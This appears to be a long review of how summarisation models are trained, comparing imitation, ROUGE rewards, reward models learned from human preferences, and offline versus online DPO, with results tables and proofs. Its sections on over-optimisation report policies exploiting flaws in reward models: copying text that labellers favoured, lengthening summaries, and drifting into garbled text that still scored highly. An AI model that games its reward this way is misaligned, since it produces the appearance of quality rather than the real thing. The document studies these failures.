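The model with the best ROUGE score wrote the worst summaries, many of which trailed off into fragments. Its summary of a Formula One race included "The race. To lead 2,000 laps." and scored 50.00. The imitation-trained model's summary scored only 41.58, although it was mostly in whole sentences. That summary also included a made-up trip to Azerbaijan. Keeping the imitation loss in training made the reward-trained model's summaries readable again, much as the penalty for moving away from the reference policy does in later methods.

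ROUGE rewards did not always make summaries worse. In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), raters compared a ROUGE-rewarded system with an earlier imitation-trained one on 100 stories and found it more relevant and more readable. The reward only influenced which sentences the system picked from the story. A separate network, trained by imitation, rewrote them, so optimising for ROUGE could not damage the grammar.

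### A reward learned from ratings

ROUGE can rank summarising systems fairly well when its scores are averaged over many articles, but training needs a score that can rank several summaries of the *same* article. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) showed that ROUGE does this badly. It used existing ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, where five crowd workers had rated each summary. The rank correlation between these ratings and different versions of ROUGE was only 0.26 to 0.29, and most of the summaries that ROUGE scored as good were not good according to the workers.

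They then trained a reward model on the ratings. The model took the article and the summary as input, without a reference summary, and its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings on unseen articles. Training it to predict which of two summaries had the higher rating worked a little better than training it to predict the ratings.

The cleanest test replaced ROUGE with this learned reward in the 2018 sentence-picking system. Three people rated the results on 20 articles. The learned-reward version got the higher rating on 75% of them and the ROUGE version on 15%, even though the learned-reward version had lower ROUGE scores. Twenty articles is a small sample, as *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (2024) found that preferences between news summarisers emerge at about 50. The larger limitation is that both versions used reinforcement learning, so the test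 shows the value of a better reward but does not compare either version with imitation.

### Labellers who rewarded copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, compared the two approaches. They started from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, without first training it on any summaries. Paid labellers chose the best of four summaries up to 60,000 times. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and used PPO to train the policy against it. They collected new comparisons of the policy's latest samples throughout training.

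On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the preference-trained policy's summaries to an imitation-trained model's 97% of the time, and to the human references 96% of the time. On news, the figures were 80% and 84%. Ziegler and colleagues rightly found these numbers worrying, because the policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Labellers slightly preferred an even simpler method, which returned the first three sentences of the text, to the policy's summaries.

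Copying did have one real advantage. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset for statements that the source did not support:

| Model | Accurate on Reddit | Accurate on news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Imitation | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Human feedback | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Imitation, then human feedback | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The imitation-trained model paraphrased badly and often swapped names. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy, but the instructions did not mention copying, so copying from the source text was the easy way to please them.

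Labellers liked copied text much better than summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that many labellers were checking for copied sentences because it is quick. On Reddit posts, labellers picked the same summary out of four as the researchers did 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and guessing would give 25%. The training succeeded in producing what the labellers rewarded, but people from the same workforce then judged the result, a practice that Ziegler and colleagues call perilous.

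### Sixty-four thousand comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 experiment, aimed to repeat it with better labels and larger models. They gave three reasons for expecting imitation not to optimise for quality: it penalises an invented fact no more than a different synonym, it copies bad demonstrations as well as good ones, and it is subject to exposure bias, though probably not much in summaries this short.

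Most of the effort went into labelling. New labellers received paid training and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers dismissed the weakest labellers. Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point confidence scale. When both summaries came from the same imitation-trained model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

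The training went as follows:

1. Starting from models in the style of GPT-3, the researchers did ordinary imitation training on Reddit users' own summaries. The filtered dataset had 123,169 of them, about two thirds concerning relationships.
2. They collected comparisons in batches, eventually 64,832. Later batches included summaries from feedback-trained policies, and so covered the kind of text that the new policies were writing.
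3. After each batch they trained a new reward model on all the comparisons so far.
4. PPO then trained the policy on a million sampled summaries, with a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.05 for leaving the imitation-trained policy. This step needs no references, so it could also use posts whose own summaries had failed the filter.

For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the last step alone took about 320 GPU-days.

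Labellers preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times larger. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, these separate comparisons with the references imply that labellers would prefer the small model's summaries to the large one's about 67% of the time. They preferred the summaries of the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model to the references around 70% of the time.

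A policy that imitated the Reddit users perfectly would win half its comparisons with them. The large imitator's 43% is 7 points below that level, and the feedback model's 61% is 11 points above it. More data or a bigger model could in principle close the imitator's 7-point shortfall, but gaining the other 11 points would mean beating the demonstrators, which imitation does not aim to do.

Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The feedback models scored highest on all four, with the largest lead on coverage. The largest feedback model got a perfect overall score on 45% of posts, compared with 20% for the imitation-trained model of the same size and 23% for the human-written references. The imitation-trained model had nearly matched the references it was trained to imitate, but those references were not very good summaries.

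In one published example, the ratings reflect a factual error in a summary. A woman with two jobs forgot to give one boss her hours at the other, so she got no shifts that week. The imitation-trained model's summary said she had "been scheduled for the wrong week", and raters gave it 5 for accuracy and 3 overall. The feedback-trained model's summary correctly said she had not been scheduled at all, and raters gave it 7 for accuracy and 5 overall.

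These policies had not resorted to copying the posts either. The paper measured overlap with the post by matching pairs of words, and the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model scored 46.0%, compared with 48.9% for the imitation-trained one. The project's own labellers again did the final judging, but in this evaluation they agreed with the researchers as often as with one another, 73% of the time.

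### Longer summaries

The feedback models had learned to write longer summaries, which raters tend to prefer. To control for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the preferred summary from the policies that wrote the pair and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. They then used it to estimate preferences between summaries of equal length. With this adjustment, the largest feedback model's win rate over the reference summaries fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the imitation-trained model of the same size.

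A sceptic of the length adjustment might count that third of the lead as a real improvement, since the task allowed up to 48 tokens and a longer summary can cover more of the post. But it also seems the easiest part of the lead to get without preferences, because training an imitator only on the longer demonstrations might recover some of it.

The reward model was biased towards longer summaries. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and other labellers compared the two versions. When the edit made the summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model and the human judges both favoured the edited version about 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people still favoured the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model did so only 63% of the time according to the main text, or 66% according to the appendix. PPO can pass this kind of bias on to the policy.

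### Which measures agreed with the judges

The 2020 experiment also tested the per-step loss more directly than most robot studies do. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries written by the same policy and checked how often each automatic measure picked the one that a labeller had picked. Guessing would give 50%. "Log probability" here is the probability that the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation-trained model gave to the summary:

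| Measure | Imitation-trained, Reddit | Feedback-trained, Reddit | Imitation-trained, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| Reward model (6.7B) | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| Log probability | 54.3% | 47.3% | 47.6% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |

The reward model agreed with a labeller about as often as a second labeller did, even on news, which it was not trained on. ROUGE and log probability predicted labellers' preferences little better than chance on the imitation-trained model's Reddit summaries, and no better than chance on summaries from a feedback-trained model. Choosing the longer summary worked at least as well as either measure.

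Log probability probably performs poorly partly because of length. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole summary, and on Reddit this measure picked the shorter of the two summaries about 70% to 74% of the time, whereas people tended to prefer the longer one. The table is also a limited test, because two samples from one policy are usually close in quality, which is why even people disagree so much about them. A measure that fails here might still distinguish a good policy from a terrible one.

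The researchers also tested what the reward model had learned by swapping the roles of people in a summary, so that the wrong person performed the action. The larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

The reward model also made some silly mistakes. One summary said that a friend had smashed the writer's phone "and now I lost a good friend". When someone corrected the last word to "phone", the score fell. Adding "What should I do?" to the end of a summary often raised the smaller reward model's score, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. The smaller model scored the unedited summary higher only 34% of the time, compared with 75% for the larger one.

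### When optimisation goes too far

A policy optimised strongly enough against a reward model will exploit mistakes like these. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately tested this by training policies against an earlier reward model with progressively weaker penalties for departing from the imitation-trained policy. As the penalty weakened, the summaries improved at first, then got worse while their predicted quality kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

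A policy with a KL divergence of 250 from the starting policy summarised a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics in text beginning "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its other summaries are in the same style, and many end with a plea for help, but they still give the rough gist of the post. The policies behind the main results had much lower KL divergences, 18 for the smaller model and 14 for the larger.

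To optimise for ROUGE or the reward model without further training, the researchers drew up to 2,048 summaries of each post from an imitation-trained model and kept the one that scored best on the chosen measure. Quality peaked earlier, and at a much lower level, when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by the reward model. Over-optimisation is therefore not specific to learned rewards. The gains from preferences still depend on stopping in time, and a rising reward does not show when to stop, so people have to read the summaries.

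### The baseline nobody could afford

The imitation-trained models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written quickly and without pay. The feedback models learned from the same summaries and then from thousands of hours of paid, closely supervised human judgement. A fair comparison would have had labellers spend the same hours writing excellent summaries to train the imitation models. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that collecting those summaries was too expensive. Later experiments have tried equal budgets, but the 2020 result alone does not show whether the feedback models did better because of a better objective or better data.

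Their transfer test shows how much the data can matter. They took the models trained on Reddit and had them summarise CNN and Daily Mail stories, with no training on news:

| Summaries of news stories | Average length (characters) | Overall rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit imitation, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 |
| Reddit feedback, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 |
| News imitation, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 |
| References | 314 | 5.54 |
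| News imitation, T5 with 11B | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the story | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model's ratings nearly matched those of an imitator trained on news, though its summaries were little more than half as long. Longer summaries again explain some of its 0.84-point lead over the imitator trained on Reddit. By the paper's estimates of how ratings rise with length, the extra 48 characters account for between 0.2 and 0.4 points. The rest of the lead suggests that what the model learned from the labellers about good summaries was not specific to Reddit.

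The results at the bottom of the table are more surprising. Raters preferred the first three sentences of a story to the reference summary, and these sentences still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after an adjustment for length. T5, a model trained by imitation outside the project, also beat the reference summaries it had learned from. Evidently, an imitation-trained model can do somewhat better than its demonstrators when decoding favours likely text, perhaps because it then avoids the demonstrators' more unusual choices.

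The researchers suspected a labelling error and checked 143 of the comparisons. In 20 of them, labellers had rated the article's first three sentences at least three points higher than the reference summary. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point of the story, and ten contained information that was not in the story. The references are "highlights" from the news sites, often written for readers who have already seen the headline.

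A news story about a Dutch firm that hired pole-dancing robots for a London event shows how the defect in reference summaries passes to a model trained on them. The story's reference summary explains that the robots are made of old car parts and have CCTV cameras for heads, but mentions neither the firm nor the event. Labellers gave it 3. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on such references produced a summary that also mentioned car parts and omitted the firm, and it got 4. The summary from the model trained with human feedback on Reddit posts included who had hired the robots and what for, and it got 5. The model trained on news references had successfully learned to imitate them, so it wrote highlights for people who had read the headline.

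### Scraped references on trial

Another popular dataset, XSum, has a worse version of the same problem. Each BBC article opens with a one-sentence summary, which XSum's creators removed and used as the reference for the rest. Some of these references contain information that nobody could infer from the remaining text, as Cao notes, so a model that imitates them faithfully learns to make things up.

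Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, asked what readers think of models trained this way. They took 100 new stories from CNN and 100 from the BBC and compared three systems. BRIO was the leading model trained on the scraped references, T0 had trained on many tasks including these datasets, and GPT-3 simply got an instruction to summarise the article in one or three sentences. Three people judged each story and named the best and worst summaries, with ties allowed:

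| System | Best, CNN | Worst, CNN | Best, BBC | Worst, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with an instruction | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |

On the BBC stories, people who ranked BRIO last often complained of misleading or incorrect information. ROUGE scores put GPT-3 and BRIO in the opposite order from the human rankings. On older articles from the same kinds of source, GPT-3 scored about 7 points below BRIO on CNN and about 20 points below it on XSum in ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest shared sequence of words.

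GPT-3 was the bigger model, and OpenAI had not published exactly how it trained this version, so the experiment does not directly test preferences against imitation. Readers also disagreed a good deal, and all three agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the stories. But the experiment does show that a model trained by imitation can reproduce its reference summaries very well and still lose, because readers wanted something else. Goyal and colleagues expect that a model trained on a large set of *good* summaries might beat GPT-3.

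This changes the interpretation of the 61% in the 2020 results. Training on preferences clearly produced better summaries than imitating what Reddit users happened to write. Part of that improvement may have come from compensating for bad demonstrations, and imitating careful writers might have achieved that part too.

### Factual accuracy and the quality of feedback

Newer work has examined more closely whether preference training makes summaries more truthful. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) replaced human labellers with a language model, mainly because human ratings are expensive. An earlier project had paid more than $30,000 for detailed ratings of 2,025 summaries. Thirteen models summarised documents that included news, medical papers, meetings and everyday dialogue. A Llama 3 model judged the summaries, and the team used DPO to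 train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 92,000 pairs of better and worse summaries.

They tried four kinds of feedback. The crudest was a single overall score from the 8-billion-parameter model itself. The most detailed came from the 70-billion-parameter version, which checked each sentence against the document and each key fact against the summary. People then judged summaries of 70 documents from each trained model, and what they found depended heavily on the feedback:

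| Model | Faithful sentences | Key facts covered | Sentences that convey a key fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before DPO | 90.2% | 63.6% | 78.4% |
| After DPO, crude feedback | 86.8% | 66.9% | 82.6% |
| After DPO, detailed feedback | 98.0% | 69.7% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3 70B before DPO | 95.3% | 65.9% | 79.2% |

With detailed feedback, the share of sentences unsupported by the document fell from about one in ten to one in fifty, and the small model outperformed one nearly nine times its size. With crude feedback, the summaries covered more but also contained more made-up content. How well preferences track accuracy depends on the judge, and a judge who gives one mark for general quality can reward a summary for sounding complete.

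Training for one quality can also reduce another. When Song and colleagues built the preference pairs from coverage scores alone, the share of faithful sentences fell from 86.4% to 84.6% on an automatic measure. Pairs built from faithfulness alone raised that share to 94.2% but slightly lowered coverage.

The comparison of DPO with imitation used only automatic scores. Imitating the datasets' human-written references cut faithfulness from 86.4% to 77.4%, while imitating the best of the thirteen models' summaries with the same loss raised it to 89.4%. DPO with detailed feedback reached 93.1%, but the automatic judge used the same checking method as the feedback, which gives DPO some advantage. The ranking stayed the same when GPT-4o was the judge.

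## Summarisation experiments with the preference data held fixed

In the human evaluations, feedback-trained summarisers differed from imitation-trained ones in both data and objective. Swamy and colleagues ran a narrower experiment on the Reddit summaries, keeping the human judgements the same and varying only how training used them. They compared *offline* preference training, which fits the policy directly to a fixed set of comparisons, with *online* preference training, which fits a reward model to the same comparisons and then uses it to score fresh summaries from the policy as the policy trains. The experiment can show whether the reward model and fresh summaries are worth the extra work, but not whether preferences beat demonstrations, because neither method is imitation.

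They usually are, although neither adds any new human judgement. Practice at recovering from mistakes is a weak explanation for text, because a language model cannot delete a token. The reward model is also not obviously simpler than the policy, since developers usually make it at least as large.

### Why the two methods should agree

Any policy can double as a reward model if we use the log probability it gives to a whole output as the score. Leaving the reference policy aside, DPO looks for the policy whose scores best predict the raters' choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose that separate reward models can express exactly the same scoring functions as policies can, apart from a constant for each post, which comparisons cannot detect. The equivalence then takes three steps:

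1. Reward-model training and direct policy training minimise the same loss over the same functions, so they find the same one. If direct training finds the policy $\hat\pi$, the reward model is $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$.
2. The online method now searches for the policy with the highest average reward plus a bonus for varied output (its entropy). The bonus stands in for the penalty on leaving the reference policy.
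3. Putting $\log\hat\pi$ in place of the reward gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. The best policy is therefore $\hat\pi$, which direct training had already produced.

For example, if 73% of raters prefer the "Maria" summary to the "Laura" one, the reward model learns a reward gap of 1.0 between them, and the best policy for that reward plus the entropy bonus writes "Maria" 73% of the time. Direct training reaches the same 73% without first fitting a reward model.

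Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result with the reference policy put back, under the extra assumption that the available policies include the ones an unrestricted search would find. Both theorems assume perfect optimisation, but they hold however few kinds of summary the comparisons cover. They also assume that the effect of each step is known in advance, which is true of adding a token to a text. A robot's new runs, however, can reveal how objects move, and the old comparisons may not contain that information.

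A related identity links self-play fine-tuning to ordinary imitation. This method needs no human comparisons. It treats each demonstration as the preferred output and a sample from the policy as the rejected one, then applies a loss like DPO's. At the start of a round the policy equals its reference, so every pair has the same weight and the expected update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

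The first term is the imitation update. The second is zero, because probabilities always add up to one:

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

If a policy writes "Maria" and "Laura" equally often, pushing down its own samples lowers each name half the time. On average these pushes cancel, leaving only the push towards the demonstrated name, though a single batch of samples adds noise. The cancellation also requires equal weights and samples from the current policy, so with DPO's loss it stops being exact once the policy has moved away from the one that wrote the samples.

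### Same comparisons, different results

The experiments used openly available Pythia language models with 1.4 or 2.8 billion parameters. Each model first had one pass of imitation training on about 117,000 Reddit summaries. From that checkpoint, Swamy and colleagues trained an offline DPO policy on about 93,000 human comparisons, and they separately trained a reward model of the same size on the same comparisons.

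For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom ones became a new pair. The policy then trained on these pairs with the same DPO loss, optimiser and number of steps as in offline training. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with the human-written references on 600 posts. The win rates are averages over three training runs:

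| Training | Win rate, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not given |
| Online DPO, starting from the imitation-trained policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Starting from the same checkpoint, online training beat offline training by 6.4 points for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger. After the smaller model had trained on the human comparisons, a second pass over them added only 2.5 points, but training against a reward model fitted to the same comparisons added 9.6. The larger model gained nothing from combining online and offline training, though with 600 posts each figure is uncertain by about two points either way.

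Offline DPO accounted for most of the improvement over imitation, at 23.5 and 24.4 points. This gain isn't a fair comparison of preference training with imitation either, because the DPO policies had 93,000 human comparisons in addition to the demonstrations.

These runs were only loosely "online". To save compute, the policy wrote all its summaries in one batch at the start, whereas PPO samples again as the policy changes. Besides using different data, the online runs calculated probabilities at the sampling temperature of 0.1, which multiplies the model's raw token scores by ten and makes the loss more sensitive to small changes in the policy. Swamy and colleagues call this standard practice, and it may not matter much, but it is a possible confounder.

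Online training might have raised the win rate by exploiting a quirk of GPT-4o, the judge, and the win rates are not adjusted for length. In one check that did not use GPT-4o, a round of online training after offline DPO also improved the penalised likelihood objective that both methods are supposed to optimise.

### Five explanations that fall short

The simplest explanation is that feedback on a policy's own summaries is more useful than feedback on summaries from other sources. Zhao and colleagues argue a version of this view in their survey, saying that online updates expose ranking failures that fixed comparisons can hide. Swamy and colleagues reply that the feedback comes from a reward model trained on the old comparisons. Given that reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without drawing any samples.

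This shows that fresh samples add no information, but they may still be useful. Nobody can run that calculation over every possible summary, and samples may show which parts of it matter without much computation. If a policy often invents names, its own samples will contain invented names for the reward model to score low, while the old comparisons may contain hardly any.

Another explanation concerns the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Other researchers had proved that offline methods cannot control this penalty unless the comparisons cover everything the policy might write. Suppose the reference policy writes the "Maria" summary 40% of the time, the "Laura" summary 40%, and gibberish 20%, and the dataset compares only the two names. DPO's loss depends on the ratio between "Maria" and "Laura". A policy that writes them 70% and 10% of the time has practically the same loss as one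 that writes them 8.8% and 1.2% of the time and gibberish the other 90%. Online training would soon sample the gibberish, and the reward model could give it a low score.

Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it fully explains it, because in earlier work adding the missing penalty to DPO did not completely close the gap, and methods with no reference policy can do well. They also point out that their online and offline runs used the same regulariser. That last point is weak, since the theory is that the same regulariser works better on the policy's own samples.

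Offline training may be a harder optimisation problem than online training. The loss was the same in both cases, so fresh samples would have to make it easier to minimise. They might do this by adding redundant information, just as extra numbers make a sudoku quicker to solve even when the original numbers already determine the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of posts for online training. Win rates rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger, so more redundancy barely helped, although the first 93,000 posts may already have supplied all that was useful.

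Online training's advantage did not depend on varied data. The human comparisons involve summaries from many policies, and a reward model might make better use of that variety than a policy would. Swamy and colleagues replaced them with a narrower dataset, in which the imitation-trained policy wrote both summaries and GPT-4o picked the winner. Offline DPO reached 56.8%, and a round of online training on top of it reached 65.2%.

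Another result from the same experiment fits their conclusion less well. Online training from the imitation-trained policy reached only 58.8%, a lead of 2.0 points over offline DPO, compared with 6.4 points in the main experiment. They find this unsurprising, because the online method was now just relabelling the same policy's samples with a less accurate judge. But a smaller lead would also be expected if much of the original advantage came from training on the policy's own samples. The change of labeller makes it hard to be sure.

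The fifth explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar summaries, which Tajwar and colleagues had suggested. Here the evidence is favourable. Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of scorer on the same comparisons and measured the likelihood each gave to held-out human choices, where guessing would score 0.5:

| Scorer | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |
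| Policy's log probabilities, no reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| DPO's log ratios to the reference policy | 0.526 | 0.545 |

Likelihood partly measures confidence, and the small multipliers on the two policy-based scores lower their confidence. But the scorers came out in the same order when each was used to pick the best of 25 summaries, a test that depends only on how the summaries are ranked. Still, a better likelihood does not guarantee a better policy. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward models with markedly different likelihoods on preference data led to policies with similar performance, averaged over 12 simulated control tasks.

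Swamy and colleagues do not reject this explanation. They argue that it leaves the main question open because all three scorers started from the same checkpoint and saw the same data, and the separate reward model was better even on familiar kinds of summary.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

They keep the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. Computer scientists call this difference a *generation-verification gap*. For example, solving a sudoku can take an hour, while checking the completed grid takes a minute.

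A policy has to anticipate how each opening will turn out, and a reward model does not. For a reward $r$ and penalty weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each next token by $e^{q/\beta}$ and rescales, where

$$q(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

averages over all the ways the reference policy might finish the text. Suppose the reward depends only on the name, at 1.2 for "Maria" and 0.2 for "Laura", and that $\beta = 0.5$. If the reference policy opens with "My sister", it goes on to write "Maria" 90% of the time. If it opens with "A relative", it does so 50% of the time. The two openings then have values of 1.15 and 0.92, so the best policy raises the odds of "My sister" over "A relative" by 61%. The reward model only has to check the name, but a policy trained directly on comparisons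 has to learn the value of every opening as well.

With equally large networks there are as many possible reward models as policies, so the number of candidates gives neither an advantage. Swamy and colleagues rely instead on the common observation that neural networks learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones. They argue that reward-model training finds a simple reward that fits the comparisons, and online training then finds the best policy for it. This limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline training searches all policies and needs more data to choose well.

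They prove that offline training restricted to this smaller set would give the same result as online training if the model can express every policy in the set. The only known practical way to impose the restriction is to train the reward model first.

Varying the size of the models gives evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. With policies of either 1.4 or 6.9 billion parameters, choosing the best of up to 25 summaries gave nearly identical win rates whether the reward model had 1.4, 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters. A larger policy raised the win rate. But the test covers only ordinary samples from a policy. On the unusual edited summaries that Stiennon and colleagues used, their larger reward model did much better than their smaller one.

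### Shrinking the difference

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on a task where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks, using the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

In one experiment, the summaries had to be two words long. With so few tokens, choosing the next one is nearly the same problem as scoring the whole output. GPT-4o supplied the training pairs, the labels, the references and the final judgements on 6,000 posts. The win rate was 6.3% after imitation, 21.9% after offline DPO and 23.2% after a further round of online training. Low win rates leave less room for differences in percentage points, but the gain from online training was also small in relative terms. It raised the odds of winning by 8%, compared with 47% for summaries of normal length.

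In the other experiment, the reward was a summary's ROUGE-L score against a hidden reference. Scoring a summary accurately would require knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and further online training scored 0.352. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so improvement was still possible.

Both predictions came true, a better record than the other explanations have, but neither test isolates the proposed cause. Two-word summaries also have far fewer possible wordings, so a fixed dataset covers more of what the policy might write, and the theory about the missing penalty would predict a smaller gap too. At a temperature of 0.1, the 25 samples for each post probably included many duplicates, so the reward model would have had few distinct summaries to rank. When ROUGE-L is the measure, a reward model that cannot see the reference will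 often rank summaries wrongly, and training on bad rankings would not help under any theory.

### The synonym problem again

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this account. They also study why a policy's own log ratios rank responses less accurately than a separate reward model does. If the cause were that a policy must learn to write good answers before it can recognise them, policies should judge badly wherever writing is hard.

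They prove that a policy can recognise correct answers while rarely writing them. It can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one even if its probability of writing a correct answer is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference policy's. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, that factor is 7.4, so if the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new policy could score all answers this way and still write a correct one only about once in 135 million.

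They also tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A model trained with the DPO loss distinguished correct routes from wrong ones in 99.3% of unseen cases, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it produced no correct routes.

Their alternative explanation is that policies are too sensitive to exact wording. A separate reward model computes its score from a condensed form of the network's internal representation of the text, in which "angry" and "mad" are close together. A policy's score comes from token probabilities, and raising the probability of "angry" at one position takes probability away from "mad". A policy that has learned to prefer a summary with one word may therefore give a lower score to an equally good summary with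 the other.

In a small experiment, models learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both kinds of scorer ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, separate reward models were still perfect, while the policy-based ones were right only about 2% of the time, much worse than guessing. The contrast was milder on a large dataset of general conversations, where Razin and colleagues averaged over six models with between one and eight billion parameters:

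| Test responses | Separate reward model | Policy's log ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Policies did better on the unfamiliar subjects, so a separate reward model is not simply the better generaliser.

This removes one piece of evidence for the idea that judging is easier than writing, which Swamy and colleagues had used to explain why their separate reward models were more accurate. As Razin and colleagues acknowledge, the idea could still explain the final policies. Moreover, the proof about recognising answers shows only that a suitable policy exists, not how many comparisons it takes to find one. Attention to exact words would also fit the ROUGE-L result, because ROUGE-L rewards exact words and the habit would do no harm there. It is less clear why the habit would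 stop mattering in two-word summaries.

### When the models cannot express the right answer

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, question the assumption behind the equivalence theorems instead. A network of limited size may be unable to express the true reward, the best policy, or both. With unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, the outcome depends on which of these fails:

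| Reward model can express the true reward | Model can express the best policy | Which method does better |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Yes | No | The reward model route, or a tie |
| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie |
| No | No | Either; a tie if both can express the same scoring functions |

A good reward model helps a limited policy because training can look for the best policy within those limits. DPO instead uses the policy's capacity to reproduce score differences between paired outputs, some of which matter little to what the policy writes. In tests with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, where another model served as the true judge, training with a reward model did better when half of the policy's layers were frozen, and DPO did better when the reward model was severely weakened.

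The summarisation experiments used models of the same size from the same starting point, so they most closely resemble the cases in the table where the methods tie. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can beat both other methods when two matching models fall short, but their proof assumes that true human preferences determine the labels for the new pairs. Swamy and colleagues labelled the pairs with a reward model, so Shi and colleagues' analysis of limited data is more relevant to these experiments.

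For that part, they consider a task with two tokens, in which $k$ out of $d$ features determine most of the reward. Such a reward is simple, but the scores that a DPO policy has to learn mix it with the reference policy's habits and may involve all $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error in the reward is of the order of

$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{ for a reward model,} \qquad \frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO}$$

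If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. This formalises the claim that a simple reward takes less data to learn than its best policy. The result holds even when both models can represent the right answer.

The proven rate for reward models requires a search for the best small set of features, which is impractical when there are many features. A practical method has a guarantee of only $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, and the proof that DPO cannot beat $d/n$ applies once $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2$. At a million comparisons in the example, these rates are 0.00007 for the impractical search, 0.001 for DPO and 0.008 for the practical method. The advantage over DPO is therefore proven only for a method that is impractical for language models, though the practical method may do better than its guarantee.

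With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, Shi and colleagues found that separate reward models outperformed DPO's implicit ones as data became scarcer. In the summarisation experiments, however, the gap stayed roughly constant as the dataset shrank. This is consistent with the idea that judging is easier than writing, since the gap would then close only when there were enough comparisons to determine the policy completely, which may be far more than anyone has collected.

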